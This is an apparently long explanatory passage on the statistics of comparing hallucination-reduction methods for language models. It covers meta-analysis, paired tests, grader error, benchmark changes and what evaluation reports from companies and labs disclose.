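| Yahoo Answers | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| HealthCareMagic | 77.3% | 82.3% |

The smaller model scored highest without retrieval. The larger model scored 2.9 points higher with Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer site, than with medical textbooks. Most of that gap comes from one set of US medical licensing questions, on which the model scored 91.7% with Yahoo Answers and 81.1% with textbooks. A ten-point difference on 1,273 questions isn't due to chance, but a public forum is unlikely to be the better source for a medical exam, so something other than document quality is probably involved.

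Even within one experiment, whether the choice of model matters more than retrieval can depend on the measure. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of retriever or documents. Their multiple-choice results support this, since accuracy without retrieval ranged from 75.7% for Mistral 7B to at least 86.4%. On the open questions, however, average overlap scores without retrieval differed by only 1.3 points between the best and worst models, and adding PubMed abstracts raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by almost as much (1.2 points). Mistral, which they describe as lagging behind the other two small models, had the highest overlap score of the three.

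Testing many combinations also makes it tempting to report only the best one. Suppose 16 retrieval setups are equally good, and their measured scores have independent chance errors with a standard deviation of about one point. The top scorer will then look about 1.8 points better than it is, on average. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the best setup usually beat no retrieval by one or two points, and picking the winner could account for much of an advantage that small. Testing the chosen setup on questions not used to choose it would remove this bias.

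### Pooling studies

A meta-analysis calculates a weighted average of the studies' effects:

pooled effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

Here yᵢ is the effect in study i, often the logarithm of an odds ratio, sᵢ is its standard error (the typical size of the chance error), and τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. If τ² is zero, large studies dominate the average. As τ² grows, the weights become more equal, because even a very large study covers only one setting.

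A 2025 meta-analysis in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* pooled 20 biomedical studies that compared a language model with and without retrieval. The pooled odds ratio for success was 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53), where a value above 1 favours retrieval. If a model succeeds at 70% of tasks without retrieval, an odds ratio of 1.35 means it would succeed at about 76% with retrieval, with an interval of about 74% to 78%.

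The outcome is general performance, as each study measured it. Inverting the ratio to 0.74 and calling it an effect on hallucination would be a mistake, because a system could improve by giving more complete answers while hallucinating just as much as before. The ratio also can't be used to rank retrieval above prompting or training, because every comparison was with the same kind of system without retrieval.

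The confidence interval describes the average effect, and a new study could easily fall outside it. The prediction interval estimates where a new study's result would fall, which is what someone choosing a chatbot for a particular exam needs to know. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions*, a meta-analysis of 39 studies, reported pooled accuracy of 63.7%, with a confidence interval from 60.3% to 67.1% and a prediction interval from 29.7% to 91.7%.

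Pooled accuracy alone is not enough to rank the products in the same meta-analysis. Copilot had the highest at 75.3%, followed by ChatGPT-4 at 73.0%. But ChatGPT-4's confidence interval ran from 67% to 79%, while Copilot's ran from 14% to 100%, so Copilot could be the best product or close to the worst.

The effect of retrieval also varies widely between clinical studies. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites one on radiology in which retrieval eliminated hallucinated answers and one on public health in which it cut the hallucination rate by more than 40%. In a third, on antibiotics to prevent a heart infection, retrieval left one model's accuracy essentially unchanged and lowered that of two others. An average of such results is a poor guide to how retrieval will perform in another hospital.

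Pooled evidence on training is harder to interpret because it often includes other methods. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* pooled 19 results from 15 studies on how often a system's first suggestion was the right disease. Systems with agents, retrieval or fine-tuning scored 52.5%, against 35.4% for models on their own. Because the three methods are grouped together, the 17-point difference can't be used to rank them.

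Even the difference between the two groups may not come from the methods. They contain different systems tested on different sets of cases, and some sets are much harder. An exploratory analysis in the same paper found that a model's accuracy fell by 5.8 points for every ten-point rise in the share of ultra-rare diseases. At that rate, a difference of about 30 points in the share of such cases would produce the whole 17-point gap. I² was 99.6%, meaning that nearly all the variation between results was more than chance would produce. (I² also rises with the size of the studies, so it doesn't give the size of the differences in percentage points.)

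*Integrating Fine-Tuning and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Healthcare AI Systems* searched for health-care systems that combined fine-tuning and retrieval and found 326 records, of which seven studies qualified. These covered tasks as different as answering questions, summarising and writing reports. The review took the more cautious approach of describing the studies in words instead of calculating an average, which was the better choice with so few studies and such varied tasks.

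### Linking studies through a baseline

Suppose one laboratory compares a new prompt with a plain model, and another compares retrieval with a plain model. A network meta-analysis estimates how the prompt and retrieval compare by dividing one odds ratio by the other:

odds ratio of A against B = (odds ratio of A against baseline) / (odds ratio of B against baseline)

An indirect comparison includes the uncertainty of both studies. On the logarithmic scale, its standard error is √(s_A² + s_B²), where s_A and s_B are the standard errors of the two studies. If the studies are equally precise, its margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide as either study's own.

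The greater danger is that baselines with the same name were measured on different questions. OpenAI's figures for o3 illustrate this, because they cover both browsing and the switch to gpt-5-thinking on the same sets of prompts. Browsing had an odds ratio of 0.19 on biographies and 0.63 on questions about specific objects. Switching to the new model had odds ratios of 0.12 and 0.17. If one lab had published only the browsing result for biographies and another only the new model's result for objects, the indirect ratio would be 0.19 / 0.17, or about 1.1, which looks like a tie. With the question sets swapped, it would be 0.63 / 0.12, or about 5, which looks like a large advantage for the new model. On the same prompts, the ratio is about 1.6 for biographies and nearly 4 for objects.

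Both laboratories in this example would have started from the same model. Hallucination studies usually also differ in the model, questions, prompt and grader, so an indirect ranking needs at least a few direct comparisons to check it against.

### Is the prompt or the model at fault?

Some researchers rank causes instead of methods. If most hallucinations come from poor prompts, a developer should start by rewriting the prompt. If they come from the model, training or a different model would be a better investment. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, propose two scores to separate these cases:

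- Prompt sensitivity is calculated for one model. It is the average distance between the model's hallucination rate under each prompt and its mean rate over all prompts.
- Model variability is calculated for one prompt. It is the average distance between each model's hallucination rate and the mean rate over all models.

Hallucinations are "prompt-dominant" when sensitivity is high and variability is low, and "model-dominant" when the reverse is true. They have a mixed origin when both scores are high and are unclassified when both are low. The cut-off for each score is the median of the tested models, which was 0.079 for sensitivity and 0.057 for variability.

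Anh-Hoang and colleagues tested five open models on 100 examples from each of three datasets. They used five kinds of prompt: a plain question, one with worked examples, one with detailed instructions, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and a vague or misleading one.

| Model | Prompt sensitivity | Model variability | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
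| Mistral 7B | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed-origin |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed-origin |
| Gwen | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed-origin |

The labels don't follow from the scores. Mistral is below both cut-offs, so it should be unclassified, not mixed. The table also gives each model a value for model variability, but this describes how models differ on one prompt, so a single model can't have a value. The median is a poor cut-off because it marks some models as highly sensitive to prompts even if all of them barely react. Adding a sixth model could also change the labels of the other five.

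Sensitivity also depends on which prompts the researchers choose. One of the misleading prompts asked about the Swiss capital, "which I think is Geneva". A model that hallucinates on 20% of questions with each of four ordinary prompts and on 40% with a misleading one would have a mean rate of 24% and a sensitivity of (4 × 0.04 + 0.16) / 5 = 0.064. Without the misleading prompt, the same model's sensitivity would be zero.

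One of the paper's examples further undermines the method. DeepSeek called Pluto the largest planet when given an instruction, but correctly called it a dwarf planet when the prompt included examples. Anh-Hoang and colleagues attribute the error to the model, but by their own rule, an error that disappears when the prompt is clarified or restructured points to the prompt as the cause.

The data is also inconsistent. The paper includes hallucination rates for GPT-4 but states elsewhere that GPT-4 was not evaluated. Llama 2's rate on the HallucinationEval dataset is 34.6% in one table and 27.6% in another.

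Even with better data, hallucinations couldn't be divided into a share caused by the prompt and a share caused by the model. The two produce each answer together, so their contributions can't be separated, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its length and its width. A developer can still usefully measure what happens when one of them changes. In this study, 38.3% of answers to vague prompts contained hallucinations, compared with 18.1% for step-by-step prompts, though few developers would choose a misleading prompt as their baseline.

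### When is a gap large enough to rank?

Suppose two methods answer the same 500 questions. Method A gives wrong answers to 100 (20%) and method B to 110 (22%). They overlap as follows:

| | B not wrong | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A not wrong | 360 | 40 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

An evaluator who ignored the overlap would treat the two results as if they came from separate sets of questions. The 95% margin of error on the gap would then be

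1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 500 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 500) = 5.0 percentage points

But both methods faced the same hard questions and the same easy ones. The 430 questions on which they had the same outcome don't help to choose between them, so only the 70 disagreements matter. If b and c are the numbers of questions that only A and only B got wrong, the paired margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 1.96 × √(70 − 0.2) / 500 = 3.3 percentage points

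The paired test is more precise, but it still doesn't establish which method is better. B's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 points lower than A's to 5.3 points higher. McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss, doesn't establish the order either. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 40 would occur about 28% of the time.

The error rates alone don't show whether A's lead is due to chance. If B had made all of A's 100 errors and ten more, the rates would still be 20% and 22%, but all ten disagreements would favour A. Ten coin tosses all land on the same side about once in 500 tries, so A's lead on these questions would be well established. A paper that publishes only the two rates omits the number of questions on which the methods disagreed, which readers need to tell these cases apart.

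The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point gap is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of disagreements / gap² = 7.84 × 0.14 / 0.02² ≈ 2,700

Testing each method on a separate set of questions would take about 6,500 questions per method to detect a two-point gap. Detecting a one-point gap would take four times as many, whether the sets are separate or shared, so a test with a few hundred questions cannot detect many of the small differences on leaderboards.

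Some medical researchers already test methods in pairs. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, compared each model with and without retrieval on questions about clinical guidelines. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* used the same design on 450 questions and applied McNemar's test to each model's change in accuracy. It also counted how many other models each model significantly beat or lost to, which shows ties more clearly than a list of scores.

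Comparing every pair among ten methods takes 45 such tests, and if all ten methods were equally good, about two pairs would still appear different at the usual 5% level. The cardiology study corrected for this with Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

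### Claims from the same response

These calculations treat every question as independent evidence, but claims from one long answer share a topic, a set of retrieved pages and often an earlier mistake. If a model attributes a discovery to the wrong scientist, the birthplace, university and prizes that follow may all be wrong too. Errors in Google's AI Overviews clustered this way.

With m claims per response and a correlation of ρ between claims from the same response, the number of independent claims that would give equally precise results is

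effective number = total claims / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

HalluHard graded up to 1,500 claims per subject, taken from 100 conversations with 15 claims each. If the correlation between claims within a conversation were 0.2, those claims would give about as much precision as 395 independent ones. At a hallucination rate of 30%, the margin of error would then be 4.5 points, instead of the 2.3 points calculated by treating the claims as independent. Adding new conversations would help much more than grading more claims from the same ones, because at that correlation even an unlimited number of claims from 100 conversations would give no more precision than 500 independent claims.

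An evaluator can resample whole conversations instead of estimating the correlation. A program draws 100 conversations at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between the two methods. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of these gaps gives the interval. Each draw must keep both methods' answers to a conversation together, or the comparison loses the advantage of pairing.

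### Ranking at equal cost or response time

The most accurate method may be too slow or expensive to use. Stepanyan and McDermott (2026) measured this trade-off for the search step of medical retrieval in *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency*. A language model compared pairs of retrieved passages and chose the more helpful one. A setup's win rate is the share of comparisons it won.

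Exact search, which checks the query against every stored passage, had the highest win rate of the indexes, at about 59%, but it was very slow. A graph index links similar passages and follows the links towards the best matches, so it checks only a fraction of the collection. One version won 53.8% of comparisons at about 50 queries a second. A service that has to handle 50 queries a second on the same hardware can't use exact search, so the graph index ranks first for that service.

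The speed of the index also changed which documents were worth searching. With exact search, a small collection of textbook passages was the best single source for systems with little computing power, because searching 17 million PubMed records took too long. With a graph index, PubMed provided better passages than the textbooks and was only modestly slower. These win rates measure the quality of the passages, not hallucination in the answers.

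Barkley and van der Merwe's trivia experiment allows a rough comparison of the methods' cost per wrong answer removed. Withholding answers when five attempts disagreed removed 257 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, while pasting in search results removed 71. But the agreement check needs about four extra answers per question, so it removes about 64 wrong answers per 1,000 extra answers. Search removes more wrong answers for the same money if one search, including the cost of reading the results, costs less than about 1.1 times as much as an ordinary answer.

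Ranking by response time can reverse the order again. A developer with enough hardware can generate all five answers at once, so the agreement check takes little longer than a single answer. Search adds a delay because it has to finish before the model can read the results. An agent that searches several times in sequence is slower still, even if each search costs little money.

Training costs less per question the more people use the model, because most of the expense comes before the first question. If training costs $20,000, a search costs one cent per question, and both remove the same number of errors, training becomes cheaper after two million questions. A popular chatbot might reach that number within hours, while a small clinic might never reach it, so the chatbot's operator could reasonably rank training above search and the clinic could rank search above training.

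## Why do rankings from different laboratories and benchmarks disagree?

Rankings of methods for reducing hallucination disagree mainly because the people who compile them count different errors, start from different baselines and use different graders. Published estimates of the effect of telling a model to be cautious, for example, range from a 5% reduction to a fall of 22 percentage points.

### Commercial rankings

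Many of the published figures come from companies that sell AI services or marketing. One of the more detailed sources, Digital Applied's *AI Hallucination Rate Benchmarks · 2026* (2026), reports that retrieval cuts invented citations by 75–90% and that an instruction to say "I don't know" cuts hallucination by 5–15%. The company sells retrieval systems and advises building retrieval before anything else.

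Digital Applied reports testing five models on 5,000 prompts: 1,800 single-fact questions, 1,600 requests to cite a paper and 1,600 questions about code. Software graded the answers by matching their text against stored answers, and people reviewed 8% of the runs. But the company publishes only ranges for its comparison of methods, without rates before and after each change, a breakdown by model or a description of what the retrieval system searched. It also gives the same range, 75–90%, for retrieval alone and for retrieval plus an instruction, so either the instruction added nothing or the range applies only to the combination.

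Some of the company's other numbers are inconsistent. The company says it ran each prompt twice and took the majority result, but two runs that disagree have no majority. It also says the best factual error rate, 4.2%, is 66% below the default, but its chart shows a default of 8.3%, which makes the reduction 49%.

Suprmind, an AI software company, says web search reduces hallucination by 73–86%. That range matches the reductions from browsing for three OpenAI models on the FActScore biographies, from 73% for gpt-5-thinking to 86% for o4-mini. If Suprmind took its figure from those results, it left out the two LongFact sets, where browsing helped o3 much less and made o4-mini slightly worse on one.

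First Page Sage, a marketing agency, reportedly found that a single instruction about uncertainty cut hallucination by 26.9%. The original study is hard to find, and without knowing its questions, models, baseline and grading method, readers can't tell what that figure measures.

SQ Magazine cites a 2025 "Nature study" in which prompts cut hallucination by about 22 percentage points. This is probably the Mount Sinai study of fabricated medical terms, which appeared in *Communications Medicine*, a journal from the same publisher as *Nature*. That study tested resistance to planted falsehoods more than ordinary factual recall.

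### Different baselines

Hallucination rates could not fall by 22 percentage points in Digital Applied's test, where no model's rate exceeded 19.1%. SQ Magazine elsewhere gives a rate of 64.1% for medical case summaries without mitigation prompts. If that was the baseline, a 22-point fall is a relative reduction of about 34%. This is still more than twice Digital Applied's upper figure for prompting, but the gap is much smaller than it first appeared.

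A baseline can also use a different model from the system it is compared with. Digital Applied says its recommended system brings hallucination "from 19% to under 1%". The 19% is the citation error rate of DeepSeek V4 without step-by-step reasoning, while the recommended system uses GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7, with retrieval and some human checking. With default settings, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 12.8% and 14.3%, so a customer who already uses one of them would see a smaller improvement than advertised.

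The same problem affects the company's ranking of models on code. GPT-5.5 Pro came first, with errors on 3.1% of prompts, but it had extended reasoning and a tool that showed it the surrounding code. Gemini 3 Pro, on its default setting, came last at 15.4%. The 12-point gap combines the effects of the model, the reasoning and the tool.

Laboratories' comparisons depend on which predecessor they choose. Two websites, Aigazine and Elite Content Marketer, reproduce figures from OpenAI's December 2025 update on GPT-5.2:

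| Hallucination rate | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses, no browsing | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| Responses, browsing | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Claims, browsing | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Aigazine summarises GPT-5.2's improvement as roughly 30 to 40%. The improvements in the table range from 14% (responses without browsing) to 47% (claims with browsing), both compared with GPT-5.1. With browsing, GPT-5.2 improves more on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-5, but without browsing the reverse is true.

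### Different kinds of error

In March 2025, *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reported on a study in which AI search tools cited news incorrectly more than 60% of the time. A year later, most chatbots with search answered around nine in ten questions correctly in the BBC news test. The tools had improved in between, but the tasks also differed. The citation task required tools to identify a particular page, while the BBC test was multiple choice, so the correct answer was among the options.

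The distinction between a wrong reference and unsupported content explains much of the disagreement about retrieval. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, the paper that introduced the HalluHard benchmark, scored the two separately. These are the relative reductions that search produced on research questions, calculated from their rates:

| | Wrong references | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
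| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 77% | 30% |

Digital Applied's range of 75–90% fits the reductions in wrong references, so it is plausible for references despite its thin documentation. The consultancy's citation test checked whether a paper's title, authors, journal and DOI (a permanent identifier) were correct, but not whether the paper supported any claim. The range would badly mislead a law firm or a hospital that took it as the reduction in false statements about what the sources contain.

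The test may also have made retrieval easy. Digital Applied checked citations against Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two databases of academic papers. If its retrieval system searched the same databases, the model only had to copy a record it found there to pass the check.

### Saturated questions

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores barely show which is better. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, and that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. If even a perfectly accurate model would be marked wrong on all of those questions, they account for about 3 of the 4.9 points that GPT-5-thinking lost, and only about 1.9 points reflect its own errors.

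A method that halved the fixable failures would reduce measured failures from 4.9% to 3.95%, a relative reduction of only 19%. A developer who compared this with a 50% reduction on a harder test would wrongly conclude that the method had worked much better there.

Saturation also explains how one model can look almost free of hallucination on one benchmark and unreliable on another. Without search, GPT-5-thinking made errors in little more than 1% of its claims on LongFact, but its average hallucination rate on HalluHard was 64.8%. LongFact's topics are well covered on the web, while HalluHard's questions require details that rarely appear online and its scoring also counts wrong citations, so neither figure is a general hallucination rate for the model.

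A developer whose users mostly ask about well-known subjects learns more from LongFact than from a benchmark with harder questions, even if most models now do well on LongFact.

### Different search tools

In OpenAI's December 2025 figures, browsing reversed the ranking of GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking. Without browsing, 16.8% of GPT-5's responses contained errors, compared with 12.7% of GPT-5.1's. With browsing, the rates were 7.3% and 8.8%. Browsing therefore cut GPT-5's rate by 57% and GPT-5.1's by 31%, but the published figures don't show whether GPT-5.1 searched less often, chose worse pages or misread them more.

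When evaluators compare different companies' models, the search tools usually differ too. For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues used the default search settings that OpenAI and Anthropic provide to developers. They left out Google's models with search because their grader couldn't open the links that Google's tool returned, and open-weight models with search because those models' interfaces had no built-in search tool. The results with search therefore compare two companies' combinations of model and search tool, and a method or model missing from them didn't necessarily do badly.

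Giving every model the same saved pages would show which one uses them best, but not which product is best at finding the right page. A product could rank first in one comparison and last in the other. Live search results also depend on the date of the test, since a page that answers a question today may not have existed a month ago.

### Changed datasets

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience and called the new version v1.1. Most models' net scores fell, which the company attributes to the new dataset rather than to worse models.

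The effect on each measure is easy to work out. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the evaluator removes 200 that every model answers correctly. A model that had 600 correct answers, 200 wrong answers and 200 abstentions now has 400, 200 and 200:

| | 1,000 questions | 800 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Net score | 40 | 25 |
| Wrong share of all questions | 20% | 25% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | 50% | 50% |

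The last row, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, stays the same because its denominator never included the removed questions. The net score falls by 15 points. If every model did answer all 200 removed questions correctly, removing them widens every gap in net score by a quarter but can't change the models' order. Removing questions that most but not all models answered correctly could also change the order.

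Comparing results across the two versions can hide a real effect. Suppose a developer measures the baseline on the old questions, then trains the model so that its wrong answers fall from 200 to 160, and tests it on the new questions. The model gets 20% of the questions wrong both times, so the training appears to have had no effect even though it eliminated a fifth of the wrong answers.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, also changed its summarisation leaderboard. In late 2025 it replaced the original short documents with longer and more varied ones, and measured hallucination rates rose. The 0.7–1.5% that SQ Magazine gives for the best summarisation models in 2025 seems to come from the old documents. Comparing it with a newer score would make it look as if summaries had become much less accurate.

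*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic made a similar change when it redesigned a test that asks Claude questions with false premises, making it harder. On the new test, Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56.7%. These scores can be compared with one another but not with scores in earlier cards.

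OpenAI's two error rates for GPT-5 Thinking moved in opposite directions between August and December 2025. In August the company reported that, with browsing, 4.5% of the model's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. In December the figures were 1.1% and 7.3%. OpenAI designed both sets of prompts to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Different prompts, longer answers, a changed grader or an updated model could each have contributed, but the rates alone aren't enough to tell which did.

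### Different graders

Checking claims by hand is slow, so evaluators usually have another model do it. For long answers, they often use SAFE, the grader released with LongFact. It splits an answer into separate claims, runs up to five web searches for each one and checks whether the results support it. But SAFE uses only the short snippets that a search engine displays. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a part of the source that the snippet omits, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to support it.

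HalluHard's grader opens the pages and PDFs, and decides for itself when it has enough evidence. To test it, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took them about ten hours. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the students' consensus:

| | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's grader | 97.0% | 87.9% |
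| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

Reading the full text seems to help most with content, but the evidence is thin. The 6.1-point difference between HalluHard's grader and SAFE amounts to about seven claims, and the whole sample came from only ten answers. The students also disagreed with each other on the content of about one claim in 13, so no grader could match all of their judgements.

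A grader can make two mistakes. It can miss a hallucination, or raise a false alarm on a correct claim. If s is the share of hallucinations it catches and f is the share of correct claims it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

Suppose method A has a true hallucination rate of 14% and method B has 10%. Suppose also that the grader is equally accurate on correct and hallucinated claims, so that 87.9% agreement means s = 0.879 and f = 0.121. The results would be:

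| Grader's accuracy | Method A | Method B | Gap | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.0% | 10.0% | 4.0 points | 29% |
| 87.9% | 22.7% | 19.7% | 3.0 points | 13% |
| 81.8% | 27.1% | 24.6% | 2.5 points | 9% |

Both methods look worse than they are, and B's measured advantage shrinks. The relative reduction falls most because false alarms inflate the baseline. Two laboratories could run the same experiment and publish reductions of 13% and 9% when the true figure is 29%.

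An equally inaccurate grader for both methods shrinks the gap but keeps the order. The order can change when the grader makes more mistakes on one method's answers. Suppose B uses retrieval and takes many details from deep inside PDFs, where a grader that reads snippets can't find them. The grader catches 90% of hallucinations from either method, but wrongly flags 3% of A's correct claims and 10% of B's:

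- method A: 0.90 × 14% + 0.03 × 86% = 15.2%
- method B: 0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 18.0%

B now looks worse, although it hallucinates less. Testing more questions wouldn't remove this bias. Researchers could correct for it by having people check a random sample of each method's answers, estimating s and f separately for each method, and solving the equation for the true rate.

That correction requires more than a single agreement figure. People agreed with OpenAI's grader on 75% of claims in the GPT-5 evaluation. If the grader had wrongly flagged a quarter of all correct claims, it could not have reported a hallucination rate below 25%, yet OpenAI used it to publish rates as low as 4.5%. The grader or the people must therefore have erred more in one direction than the other, and the size of that imbalance matters more for the published rates than the 75% does.

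Grading by matching text costs less, but it has its own bias toward models with retrieval. A model with retrieval can copy a name or date in the form the source uses, while a model working from memory may give the same fact in different words and be marked wrong. Digital Applied reports that its reviewers corrected 1.7% of the automatic grades they checked. If the 92% of grades they did not review contain mistakes at the same rate, that error rate is large compared with the lowest hallucination rate of 4.2%.

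### What the laboratories disclose

In 2025 OpenAI published several hallucination tests for GPT-5. The company reported rates per claim and per response, with and without browsing, and had people check the grader. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has one test. It uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI reports the share of responses with any error and how often the new model repeats the flagged error.

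The denominator of the first measure is clear, but the section of OpenAI's card doesn't name the grader or say whether the models could browse. It also describes no adjustment for length, although OpenAI adjusts for it in the same card's health tests. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the improvement is largest at very low reasoning settings. The gain should therefore be smaller for a user who runs both models at high effort.

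In October, OpenAI listed only this test under hallucinations in its card for GPT-6.1 Terra. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an OpenAI update from the same month, also lists only this test there.

Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, cover other failures. On ECLeKTic, a multilingual set of factual questions, *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that 12.1% of the model's responses were incorrect and 55.2% were "unsure", which leaves 32.7% correct if every response falls into one of these three groups. Incorrect answers would then be 27% of attempted answers and 18% of responses that were not correct. Besides the false-premise test, the tests include MASK, which measures whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes is false. A model that believed its own false claims could do well on MASK and still hallucinate.

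Readers can't rank the two companies' models from these cards because OpenAI's rate is a share of responses in conversations that had already gone wrong once, while Anthropic's closest equivalent is a share of short factual questions in many languages. Outsiders trying to fill the gap face a practical obstacle with Google's Gemini. If an independent grader can't open the links behind an answer, as happened to Fan and colleagues, it can't check whether the sources support that answer.

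Even a headline number from a single company can move. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the hallucination rates had changed within hours:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% |
| Percentage-point reduction | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Relative reduction | 66% | 79% |

The revision reduced the improvement in points but increased it in relative terms. OpenAI told Fortune it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. That may well be right, since the model a company tests during development can differ from the one it releases. But a ranking based on the first figures would show a different effect for the same two models than one based on the revised figures. Corrections like this need a dated note that explains what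 changed.

### Selective reporting and the case for internal tests

A company that runs many tests can publish only the favorable results, and readers cannot tell how many others there were. Selection can also happen later, when people repeat only one of the published results. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records two claims that OpenAI made for GPT-5.5 Instant over GPT-5.3 Instant: 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI disclosed both figures, but a ranking uses only one, and people writing headlines are likely to choose the larger.

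Tests built from an older model's flagged mistakes tend to favour the new model, yet the reduction was smaller on the flagged conversations, perhaps because those questions are difficult for both models.

Laboratories have good reasons to use private tests. They can see what people actually ask, and can test the model with the same tools and instructions that customers get. Public benchmarks consist largely of trivia or questions chosen to be difficult, and a model may have been trained on the published ones. Privacy is also a sound reason not to publish users' conversations.

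The reply works well for the GPT-5 tests from 2025, which used prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. It works less well for the test in the GPT-6 cards, which used real conversations that had been flagged. OpenAI says these conversations are especially prone to hallucination and warns against treating their error rates as rates in ordinary use.

A benchmark can keep questions private and still allow outside checks. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the AA-Omniscience questions and withholds the rest. When it launched v1.1, it compared scores on the two groups across 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991, with public scores 0.2 points lower on average. This is good evidence that the published questions haven't given models much of an advantage and are a fair sample of the private ones. A laboratory could do the same with invented conversations modelled on real ones, or let an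 outside evaluator run the private set.

### The least a report must disclose

Another evaluator can compare a reported effect with their own only if the report contains:

- The questions: where they came from, how the evaluators chose them and which version of the dataset they used. Questions with a false premise or no answer need a separate count.
- The baseline and the intervention: the exact model version, reasoning setting, prompt and tools in each, so that a reader can see whether more than one thing changed.
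- The search system, if there is one: what it searched, when, and whether both sides received the same documents.
- The definition of an error: whether it covers false statements, claims that the source doesn't support, wrong references or all of these.
- The counts: correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on both sides. For long answers, this means the number of correct and wrong claims as well as the number of responses with an error.
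- The grader: which person or model it was, what evidence it could read, and how often it missed errors and raised false alarms on each side's answers.
- The other tests that the evaluators ran on the same comparison, including those that showed no improvement.

The counts take up the least space and are the most useful. For short questions there are only six, and a reader can calculate every rate and effect size from them. Digital Applied's comparison of retrieval with prompting would need nine, three each for the baseline and the two methods. A reader could then at least see whether the instruction that cut hallucination by 5–15% also reduced the number of correct answers.
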